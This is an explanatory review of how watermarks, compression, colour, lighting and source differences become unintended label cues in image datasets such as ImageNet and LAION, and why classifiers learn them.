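# Watermarks, compression artefacts, colour errors and lighting as unintended label cues in image datasets

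## What is a shortcut in an image dataset?

ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition systems, has a class called "carton" for cardboard boxes. Many training photographs in this class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the watermark names a carton factory or a contact person there. A system trained on these photographs can learn to label any picture with such writing "carton", even one of a goldfish.

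A watermark is one of many traces that an image can pick up before it enters a dataset. Cameras add noise, websites compress files, software converts colours, and hospitals stamp dates on scans. Most of these traces are harmless, but a trace can become a shortcut when it is more common under one label than under the others, because a model can then use it to predict the correct label without recognising what the image shows.

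### Pixels, labels and training

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel usually holds three numbers, for red, green and blue (RGB). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. A colour space defines which visible colour each triple of numbers represents, so software that assumes the wrong one shifts the colours of the whole picture. Most photographs on the web have also gone through lossy compression, usually JPEG, which shrinks a file by discarding detail that people hardly notice and leaves faint marks in the pixels. Many files also contain Exif metadata, which are text fields such as camera model, exposure time and date. A classifier normally receives the pixels without the metadata, but the camera also leaves traces in the pixels.

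An image classifier is a program that takes those numbers and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "carton" or "broom". Nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers gather labelled images, set some of them aside as a test set, and use the rest, the training set, to adjust the program's parameters until its average error is small. For N training images x with labels y, and a model f, training minimises

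$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Nothing in this formula refers to cardboard. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average penalty is worth learning, wherever it comes from.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) demonstrate a shortcut with a small example. They trained a simple classifier on two groups of points that differed only in height, and it drew a level line between them. When they moved some points of one group sideways, as an artefact would, and trained again, the line tilted. The level line would still have separated the groups perfectly, but the sideways shift was now informative as well, and the classifier used it.

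Many systems reuse a visual encoder that somebody else has trained. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which these systems use to classify, search or describe images. They therefore inherit whatever the encoder has learned to detect. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity between two embeddings depends partly on how the images were compressed and which camera took them.

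### Artefacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

An artefact is a property of an image that comes from how it was taken, processed or published rather than from the object the label names. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists blur, changed brightness, shifted hue, pixel noise and watermarks as artefacts that data collection can introduce by accident. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an artefact and a label that holds in the dataset but not in the task the model is meant for. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link and fails when the link is absent. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model has not learned, so finding one in the data does not show that the model relies on it.

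Shortcuts include much more than artefacts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, and treats many known failures in vision and language as examples. In its toy example, the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the shapes in these positions, but did no better than guessing when they appeared in other places.

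At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People assume the rule is shape, but nothing in the data favours it, and this network learned to use position. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The shortcut a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

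The older name for the problem comes from Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for appearing to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he certainly could not. The questioners were unknowingly jerking their heads slightly upward at the correct number of taps, and Hans stopped when he saw the movement. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gives right answers for a wrong reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to image classifiers, including one that recognised horses.

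Geirhos and colleagues add a case that is even closer to an image artefact, though it rests on a colleague's recollection. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish very similar colours despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint on the walls. The cue came from how the experimenters had made the walls, and the rats could no longer distinguish the colours once the experimenters controlled for smell.

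### When an artefact does harm

An artefact is a harmful label cue if a model can detect it in its input pixels, the artefact is more common with some labels than others in the training data, and that difference does not hold where people use the model.

A model can learn a cue only if it is still in the image after preparation. Besides the Chinese writing, carton photographs often have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), models are unlikely to have learned these corner marks, because images are usually cropped to the centre, which removes them. Preparation can also add a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that needed square inputs, so the images were padded at the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was uniformly blue, and the network used it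 to recognise aeroplanes.

A mark that appears equally often under every label is useless for telling the labels apart. Anders and colleagues noticed that the Latin-letter watermark in the corner of carton images also appears in other classes, which makes it a weaker clue than one found almost only on cartons. But a mark can be a very good clue even if it appears in other classes and is missing from most images in its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset has 1,000 equally common classes, and that a watermark appears on 20% of carton images and 0.1% of all others. The chance that a picture belongs to "carton" is 0.1% before looking at it, and about 17% given the watermark.

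The absence of a feature can also be a label cue. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found ImageNet classes whose scores drop when Chinese characters appear in the picture, so an image without them scores higher for those classes.

The dataset alone cannot show whether the difference will hold where the model is used. If a wholesale marketplace runs a carton classifier on its own sellers' listings, the same watermarks may appear at the same rates and continue to help the classifier. Images from a camera above a recycling belt will never contain them. The same model's reliance on watermarks is therefore a defect at the recycling belt, but arguably not in the marketplace until the sellers change their watermark.

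A watermark is excellent evidence that an image is a stock photograph, but whether it is a shortcut depends on the exact task. Agencies usually stamp their previews and deliver clean copies to paying customers. If a classifier has to catch unpaid previews on a company's website, the watermark is close to being the definition of the target. If it has to find all stock photographs, including paid ones, the watermark is a shortcut, because a model that relies on it will miss the paid copies. The watermark is also a shortcut if all the training examples came from one agency and the model has learned that agency's logo.

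ImageNet also has shortcuts of this kind. Bykov and colleagues pasted random seven-character strings onto 998 images and checked which class scores in 20 networks best separated the marked images from the unmarked ones. For Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, the top classes were naturally associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", but for Chinese characters they were not. Bykov and colleagues call only the Chinese-character result a Clever Hans effect. That seems right, although a model that predicts "book jacket" whenever it detects lettering will still misclassify a photograph of something else with text stamped on it.

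Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and Anders and colleagues say that the line between artefact and harmless feature often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model. So no program can identify a shortcut from pixels and labels alone, because someone has to state the task first.

### Why the test set does not show it

Hans did well in public because he could see his questioners. A classifier can likewise rely on unintended cues during testing if the test set comes from the same source as the training set. This is usually the case, because developers collect one set of images and split it at random. Every artefact then occurs at about the same rate in both parts, so a rule that exploits it scores as well in the test as it did in training.

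Zhou and colleagues imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each place supplies 1,000 scans, and that 50 of the hospital's and 600 of the centre's show cancer. The rule "timestamp means cancer" is then right on 950 scans from the hospital and 600 from the centre, or 77.5% of the total, and a random test set drawn from the same scans would show about the same accuracy. At the general hospital alone, no scan has a stamp, so the rule always predicts "no cancer". Its accuracy rises to 95%, but it misses all 50 patients with cancer.

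Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan, and much of its success came from guessing based on how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier also had excellent test scores. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag in the lower left corner. People had worked with these images for years without noticing the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the predicted label changed from "car" to "horse".

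Carton is a partial exception. None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set, the held-out images on which researchers usually report accuracy, has the watermark. Li and colleagues note that ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets only 48% of these images right, against 76% over all classes. Cartons may be hard for other reasons, so the low accuracy by itself is weak evidence that the network relies on the watermark. Still, anyone who checked accuracy class by class could have seen the shortfall. Few would have noticed it in the overall accuracy, because a shortfall of 28 points in one class out of 1,000 lowers that figure by less than 0.03 points.

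Collecting more images from the same places does not help, because the new images have the same bias. Testing a model on images where the link between artefact and label is missing or reversed does expose a shortcut. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes such a test, using chest X-rays with a different symbol added for each of five diagnoses. In training, 81% of the images carried the symbols of the diagnoses that applied, 9% carried the symbols of those that did not, and 10% had no symbols. For each diagnosis, one test set had its symbol on all the positive images and another had it on all the negative ones. A model that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second, while one that relies on the lungs should do about equally well on both.

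### Backgrounds, lighting, wrong labels and poisoning

Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach. The grass is a shortcut but not an artefact in the sense used here, because it belongs to the scene, as do the objects that tend to appear next to the labelled one. A rough test is to imagine a second photographer recording the same scene with another camera and publishing it on another website. The grass would still be there, but the watermark, compression marks and camera noise would be different or gone. The hospital's metal token counts as an artefact even though it is physically in front of the detector, because a scan of the same patient at another hospital would not show it.

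Lighting effects can come from the scene or from how the picture was made. Low evening sun is part of the scene, and any photographer would have captured it. The effects of a flash, a long exposure or the camera's colour correction come from how the picture was made. The two kinds can look alike in the finished image. For example, an orange cast may come from the sunset or from a wrong camera setting. Suppose professional sellers photograph goods with one label in a studio, while private sellers photograph goods with another label by kitchen lamplight. A model can then use the lighting to identify the type of seller and predict the label, as it could with any other artefact.

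A shortcut is a different fault from a wrong label. The watermarked carton photographs do show cartons, and checking every label in the class would reveal no errors.

Deliberate poisoning looks more similar, since the pattern an attacker plants also predicts a label. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small trigger to images of many classes and changes their labels to a chosen target. Anders and colleagues compared this with an accidental artefact on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. To imitate the artefact, they put a tiny patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images and left the labels alone. To imitate the attack, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those as aeroplanes. A standard method for detecting backdoors, which looks for outliers in the network's internal activity, picked out the relabelled images perfectly but did barely better than chance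 on the patched images whose labels were unchanged.

This is probably because only the patch connects a relabelled frog with "aeroplane", whereas a real aeroplane with a patch is still an aeroplane and does not stand out. The exact scores matter little, since the experiment used one patch and one weak network with accuracy below 50%. But the reason behind them is general, and it suggests that defences against poisoning may not catch accidental leaks.

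A deliberate shortcut can differ from an accidental one only in intent. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes stamping each training image with handwritten digits that give its class number, so that a network trained on the images learns little besides the digits. The labels stay correct and the objects stay visible, as they do in images with a carton seller's watermark.

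## How do artefacts enter scraped and crowdsourced images, and why unevenly across labels?

The carton watermark seems to have entered ImageNet by accident. Li and colleagues suspect that it reflects the web, where carton factories put their names on product photographs. If so, the factories added the watermark, a search engine returned their photographs for the word "carton", and the dataset's builders downloaded them. The watermark became a label cue because few of the other 999 class names would bring up photographs from carton factories.

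### From a class name to a website

Zhou and colleagues attribute the artefacts they list to ordinary causes, such as a moving camera, artificial light or data lost in transmission. They suppose that these artefacts can become correlated with labels when people build datasets by web scraping (collecting images automatically from websites) or crowdsourcing (asking many people to supply or check images). They did not measure how often this happens.

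Websites add traces in bulk. A site may shrink every upload to a few standard sizes, recompress it at a fixed quality, convert it to one file format and stamp a logo on it, whatever the picture shows. The traces still end up unevenly spread across labels, because different class names lead to different sites. If each site treats all its images alike, the share of images with label y that have artefact a is

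$$P(a\mid y)=\sum_s P(s\mid y)\,P(a\mid s)$$

where P(s|y) is the share of the label's images that come from site s, and P(a|s) is the share of that site's images that have the artefact.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a marketplace stamps 80% of its pictures and a photo-sharing site stamps 1%. If 60% of the carton images but only 5% of the goldfish images come from the marketplace, and the rest from the photo-sharing site, then about 48% of the carton images have a stamp, against 5% of the goldfish images. The marketplace stamps both kinds of picture at the same rate, so the whole difference comes from how often each search leads there. The same arithmetic applies to traces that people cannot see, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured a weak link between classes and JPEG settings in ImageNet.

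### How ImageNet's builders chose and checked images

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how the builders searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. An engine typically returned no more than a few hundred to a thousand images, so the builders added more queries. For "whippet", a breed of dog, they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The Chinese queries for "carton" plausibly led to Chinese factories' pages, though that is a guess.

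This procedure fixed each image's candidate label before anyone had checked the image. An image returned by the "whippet" query could enter the dataset only as a whippet (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020). According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the automatic tools took these provisional labels from the text or category at the image's source, often the photo-sharing site Flickr.

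Workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the candidates. They saw the definition of one concept with a grid of images, and selected those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the builders kept it only if a convincing majority agreed. This worked very well as a check on labels. Russakovsky and colleagues went through 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors.

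Workers checking whether an image showed a carton would accept one with a watermark, because it still showed a carton. The instructions encouraged them to select images regardless of clutter or occlusion, which made the dataset more varied but gave them no reason to reject watermarked photographs. Workers also judged one class at a time, so someone who noticed Chinese writing in many carton images could not tell that goldfish images rarely had any. The vote may even have raised the share of watermarked images, if these came from sellers' pages that reliably showed cartons while other sites returned irrelevant pictures that workers rejected.

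An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues suggests that the search term used to find an image still influences its ImageNet label after workers have voted on it. They had new workers label 10,000 validation images in more detail, and 2,156 of these contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, most workers picked a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Models still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than if they had chosen one of the objects at random, so they had probably learned to predict what the dataset's builders had searched for.

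At least some of the clues here are content rather than artefacts. Many images in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, also show a military uniform, but few images in the uniform class show the helmet, so a model that detects both can predict "pickelhaube". An artefact that came with the search results would have passed the vote in the same way.

The way ImageNet was built may also explain why the validation set lacks the watermarks. Russakovsky and colleagues took the training images from the existing ImageNet, collected further images by the same method, and split only the new ones at random into validation and test sets. If 20% of the training cartons had the watermark (an invented figure), a random sample of 50 would contain none about once in 70,000 draws. The absence is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the later searches probably returned images from a different mix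 of websites.

### Captions in place of labels

Most datasets for training large visual encoders have no list of classes. LAION, for example, consists of about two billion images with the text that accompanied them on the web. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024), the pairs come from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects data by crawling the web. LAION's builders used CLIP, a family of visual encoders trained to match images with their captions, to keep only pairs whose image and text had similar embeddings. The captions serve as labels, and the similarity score replaces the crowdworkers' vote used in crowdsourced datasets.

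Like the workers' vote, the score measures whether the picture fits the words. A photograph of a carton fits the caption "carton" with or without a factory's name across it. Li and colleagues found that CLIP models recognise cartons more often when the picture has a watermark, so the filter could even favour the marked copy. They also found watermarked carton images in LAION, but it is unknown whether the filter favoured them.

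To their knowledge, this is the first real-world example of a shortcut in a dataset of that size. Acquisition settings also vary with the caption. Stojnić and colleagues report that pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

### When contributors take the photographs

Crowdsourced workers may check existing images or supply their own. ImageNet's workers only verified other people's pictures, so their own phones and homes didn't affect the images. A worker who supplies photographs may send fifty of the same kettle, all taken with one phone, in one room, on one evening, so the pictures share that phone's artefacts and that room's lighting. The formula above still holds if s stands for a contributor instead of a website, and the danger is greater because a label may depend on only a handful of people.

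Suppose that 100 people each contribute 50 photographs to a dataset with 20 labels. If each person photographs only one object, the images for each label come from about five phones and five homes, and a model can predict the label by identifying the home instead of the object. Having each person photograph all 20 objects produces a dataset of the same size in which the home doesn't predict the label. Contributors could still introduce a cue by photographing the kettle in the kitchen and the pillow in the bedroom, so a careful protocol would also randomise the room, lighting and time of day.

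A random split hides this leak too, because each person's kitchen appears in both the training and the test images. Keeping all of a contributor's pictures on the same side of the split would reveal it, but only if the organisers had recorded who sent each picture.

Yale Faces B is a laboratory dataset of portraits labelled by the person's identity. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports that a network trained only on a 20 by 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each picture, away from the face, identified people far more often than chance. Something in the corner must differ from person to person, perhaps the background or the light during each person's session. A contributor to a crowdsourced dataset who photographs one object in one sitting creates the same conditions.

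### One source for each label

A dataset is most vulnerable to unintended label cues when each label comes from a different source. In Zhou and colleagues' hypothetical cancer example, both hospitals supply scans with and without cancer. Suppose instead that one supplied all the cancer scans and the other all the healthy ones. A model that identified the hospital correctly in 95% of scans would then also give the correct diagnosis in 95%, both in training and on a random test split. At either hospital alone, it would give nearly every patient the same diagnosis. Reweighting the training images could not correct this, because the dataset would contain no healthy scans from the hospital that supplied the cancer scans to upweight.

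When a new disease such as COVID-19 appears, the first scans of it come from the hospitals treating it, while older archives offer plenty of scans that cannot show it, so dataset builders understandably take the two labels from different sources. Li and colleagues cite tests in which models that diagnosed COVID-19 did significantly worse once cues such as hospital tags were removed. Separate sourcing would produce that result, although tags can also become cues in a dataset that mixes its sources unevenly across labels.

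Artefacts can also become label cues when someone processes one label's images differently from the rest. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* left the class "fruit" out of one of its datasets because the pictures had been given white backgrounds, which alone would have identified the class. A detector of AI-generated images can have the same problem if its real photographs are JPEG files and its generated images are in another format.

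Separate sourcing matters more when a model can easily tell the sources apart. Wachinger and colleagues could tell which dataset a brain scan belonged to with 71.5% accuracy, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026). Researchers have studied this question in most detail for ordinary photographs.

### Can a model tell which dataset an image came from?

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset". As Saleknia and Sabokrou recount, they took images from 12 widely used datasets, computed simple descriptions of the pixels, and trained a classifier to identify which dataset each image came from. The classifier did significantly better than chance. Torralba and Efros attributed its accuracy to differences in scenes, photographic style and framing, and recommended ways to build less biased datasets.

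Liu and He repeated the test with much larger datasets whose builders had aimed for variety. Their main experiment used YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (images and texts from the wider internet) and DataComp (drawn from Common Crawl). They trained a network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It named the correct dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

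As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise small training sets of this kind, but on new images it did no better than guessing. It therefore needs a real difference between the datasets to tell which one a new image came from.

Their results also fit the idea that an image's source affects its pixels. The network's accuracy at telling three datasets apart ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% across all 20 possible combinations from a set of six. It was lowest for CC, DataComp and LAION, and the network often confused DataComp with LAION. Liu and He attributed this confusion to the datasets' common origin, since both contain images from Common Crawl that were selected with CLIP.

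It is harder to say how much of the 84.7% comes from artefacts. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or lowered the resolution, then trained new networks on the results. Accuracy fell, but only to 78.1% after strong blurring and 78.4% at 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the networks use more than low-level traces. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained classifiers on one kind of information at a time from the same three datasets.

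| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail, in greyscale | 79.2% |
| Images rebuilt by an autoencoder, which may remove compression marks | 77.4% |
| A paragraph-long caption written by another model, with no pixels | 66.1% |
| All pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour per image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The caption result is good evidence that the datasets differ in content, because captions contain no compression marks. Zeng and colleagues found more outdoor scenes and people in YFCC and more digital graphics in DataComp. The difference in average colour could reflect either content or processing. YFCC images are darker, but that may just be because Flickr users upload fewer product shots on white backgrounds.

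Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that image size is a much bigger clue than these studies suggest. The datasets contain images of different typical sizes. All are resized to 224 by 224 pixels for the network, but enlarging a small image leaves different marks from shrinking a large one. To test this without differences in content, they generated textures that depicted nothing and gave them to three networks trained on the real images. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

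Their other evidence is weaker. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72% when they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to the usual size, but shrinking also removes real detail. In Liu and He's experiment, accuracy fell only about six points at 64 by 64 pixels, with a hundred times as many training images, so marks left by resizing may matter most when training images are scarce.

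Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They take this to mean that the datasets barely differ in content, even though the captions alone gave 66%. That goes too far, because grouping finds the largest differences among images, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss smaller ones that still identify a dataset.

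When each label comes from a different source, both kinds of difference are a problem because a model can use either one in place of the object. Following the same collection procedure twice is not enough to prevent this. Other researchers later tried to recreate ImageNet's validation set by copying its collection process, and the result, ImageNetV2, looks very much like the original. Liu and He trained a network on 8,000 images from each set, and it could tell them apart with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A team that collects images of one label this year and another next year should therefore expect a model to be able to tell the years apart, even if the instructions are identical.

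## Why does a model learn an artefact when the object itself is visible?

A watermark can be worth learning even when the object is in plain view, because training rewards any cue that lowers the average error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 classes of 1,300 images each, and that 400 of the carton images and 0.1% of all other images have a watermark. By Bayes' rule, the watermark raises the probability of "carton" from 0.1% to

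$$P(\text{carton}\mid\text{mark})=\frac{\frac{400}{1300}\times 0.001}{\frac{400}{1300}\times 0.001+0.001\times 0.999}\approx 23.5\%$$

The watermark is about 308 times as common in carton images (30.8%) as in other images (0.1%). Seeing it therefore multiplies the odds of "carton" by about 308, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If the object's appearance favours goldfish over carton by 20 to 1, the watermark changes the odds to about 15 to 1 in favour of carton.

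The calculation assumes that the two cues are independent given the class, which means that the watermark is as common on cartons that look a little like goldfish as on other cartons. This assumption may well be false, but a model could hardly learn that from this dataset because it contains only one or two watermarked goldfish.

On images like those in the training set, "carton" is the better guess. If someone stamps the same mark on every picture, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the correct odds return to 20 to 1 for goldfish, but the trained model still multiplies the odds of "carton" by 308 and so still favours it.

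If a goldfish is so clear that its appearance favours goldfish by 10,000 to 1, the odds still favour goldfish by about 32 to 1 once the watermark is counted. A model that weighed both cues correctly would follow the watermark only in pictures where the object is unclear. If a model labels an unmistakable goldfish as a carton, it has either learned too little about goldfish or given the watermark more weight than the statistics justify.

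### Strength and coverage

A cue's predictive strength is how far its presence shifts the odds of a label. Its coverage is the share of images that carry it. The hypothetical watermark is a strong cue, but it appears in only about 1,700 of 1.3 million images, or 0.13%. Even if it corrected a mistake on each of the 400 marked cartons, average accuracy would rise by 0.03 percentage points. On images from a website that stamps all its pictures, the same cue could affect every prediction.

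A cue can be much rarer than this. If the watermark appeared on only 13 images, all of cartons, it would cover one image in 100,000, and every training image with the watermark would still be a carton. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks learn cues this rare. In three sets of small images, each with at least 50,000 training examples, they added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

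For the strongest pattern, a patch of random noise over the whole image, three marked examples were enough to raise this count significantly on all three datasets. Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% regardless of the pattern or the number of marked examples. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from the other classes, accuracy fell noticeably more once training had included about 10 to 100 marked examples. Strong noise also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without it, so only the additional fall is due to the learned link.

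Three images can outweigh tens of thousands because a fixed pattern pushes the same parameters in the same direction each time it appears, and no image from another class pushes them back. In a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues found that the effect jumps almost as soon as the share of marked images rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong compared with the normal variation in its pixels.

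They also tried a more natural cue. From a collection of photographs labelled by both object and setting, they removed every training image with one setting, such as autumn or dim light, and put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials with ten such images, the model mislabelled other objects in the same setting as that class significantly more often. The other four trials showed no significant increase, so a rare cue can mislead a model but does not always do so.

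### Cramér's V

Many artefacts have more than two values. A JPEG file, for instance, has one of many quality settings, and each may be slightly more common in some classes than in others. Cramér's V summarises all these differences in one number from 0 to 1:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

Here n is the number of images, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns in a table that counts the images by class and setting. χ² is the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over all cells, where the expected count is what the cell would contain if class and setting were unrelated.

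Suppose one class has 60 high-quality and 40 low-quality files, and the other has 40 and 60. Every expected count is 50, so each of the four cells contributes 10²/50 = 2, so χ² = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2.

V does not distinguish strength from coverage. In this example every file carries the cue, but the cue is weak. High quality raises the probability of the first class only from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The invented carton watermark has a likelihood ratio of 308 but covers only 0.13% of the images, and its V is about 0.27, not much higher than the V in this example.

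Stojnić and colleagues measured a V of 0.047 between class and JPEG settings in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. They call these values low and hard to interpret, and use them only to compare the two datasets. Chance makes the values even harder to interpret, because with 1,000 classes, 1.3 million images and fewer than 1,000 possible settings, an uncorrected V would be about 0.03 even if class and setting were unrelated.

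### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which of several equally predictive cues networks use. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce the error. Simplicity bias is the tendency of such training to produce simple rules, which often helps networks cope with new data.

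Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes. Each of their examples was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number separated positive from negative examples. On each of the other numbers, positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to determine the label.

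They then shuffled the values of a number among the test examples, which destroys its link with the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex ones together made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers and one simple one.

Their image experiment more closely resembles a watermarked dataset. They stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck, and trained four standard image networks to tell the two kinds of picture apart. All four relied entirely on the digit. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle photographs, so it could have learned to recognise the vehicles.

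A network can learn a simple cue instead of a complex one even when the simple cue is less reliable. In another test, the simple number predicted the label correctly for 95% of examples, and each complex number did so for 100%. Small networks used only the simple number and scored about 95% on new data. When the simple number was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

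These results do not transfer directly to cartons, because every training picture in the image experiment had a digit. In the invented carton class, 900 of the 1,300 pictures have no watermark, so a network must learn something else to classify them. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely.

A model learns an artefact partly because a cue learned early leaves little error for later cues to correct. With the usual loss for two classes, the size of the correction from an image is one minus the probability the model gives to the right label. The correction is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 99%. Once a watermark has raised the probability to 99% for the marked cartons, the model learns almost nothing more about cardboard from those images. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical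 account by Pezeshki and colleagues of how training can miss useful features in this way.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues describe each feature by its predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied the two separately and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier to see whether the model used a feature more than its predictivity justifies.

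In an experiment by Hermann and colleagues, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label with 90% reliability. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape. It still did so when the researchers fixed the ratio of the shapes' sizes and made the larger shape less reliable than the smaller one. In tests that used lists of numbers instead of images, the bias was larger in deeper networks and much smaller in networks without nonlinear steps.

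The simplest case shows how the two properties combine. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model with two inputs: the object, which has strength β<sub>c</sub> and is always right, and an artefact, which has strength β<sub>s</sub> and agrees with the label in a share α of the images. The artefact dominates learning if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

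If the artefact agrees with the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the object. At 60% agreement, it must be more than five times as strong. The two sides of the inequality are also the sizes of the first training step for each input when the model starts from zero. With long enough training, this linear model would stop using the artefact, because the object always agrees with the label.

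For nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues derived a rule that does not depend on when training stops. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the feature's scale and μ is how far it separates the classes. Features that are right 90% and 85% of the time have μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature has more influence if its scale is at least 24% larger. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in a ninth derivative, so the result shows which feature has more influence but is a poor guide to how much more.

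Hermann and colleagues also used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, where the bird indicated the label with 99% reliability. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. By itself, that reasoning is circular, because any overuse of the background would count as availability. Their next test is better evidence, because accuracy on the mismatched pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, covered parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

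### Which cue will a particular network use?

The simplest cue may not be the most available one. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a different place for each digit. A linear rule can identify the digit perfectly from this pixel, so by Shah and colleagues' definition no cue could be simpler. A network trained with SGD still relied more on the handwriting, while one trained on the same images with Muon, a newer optimiser, relied more on the pixel.

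Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the order in which the optimisers learn features. SGD learns the strongest feature first, and a single pixel is weaker than a whole digit, whereas Muon learns all features at about the same rate. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon did better on images without the pixel.

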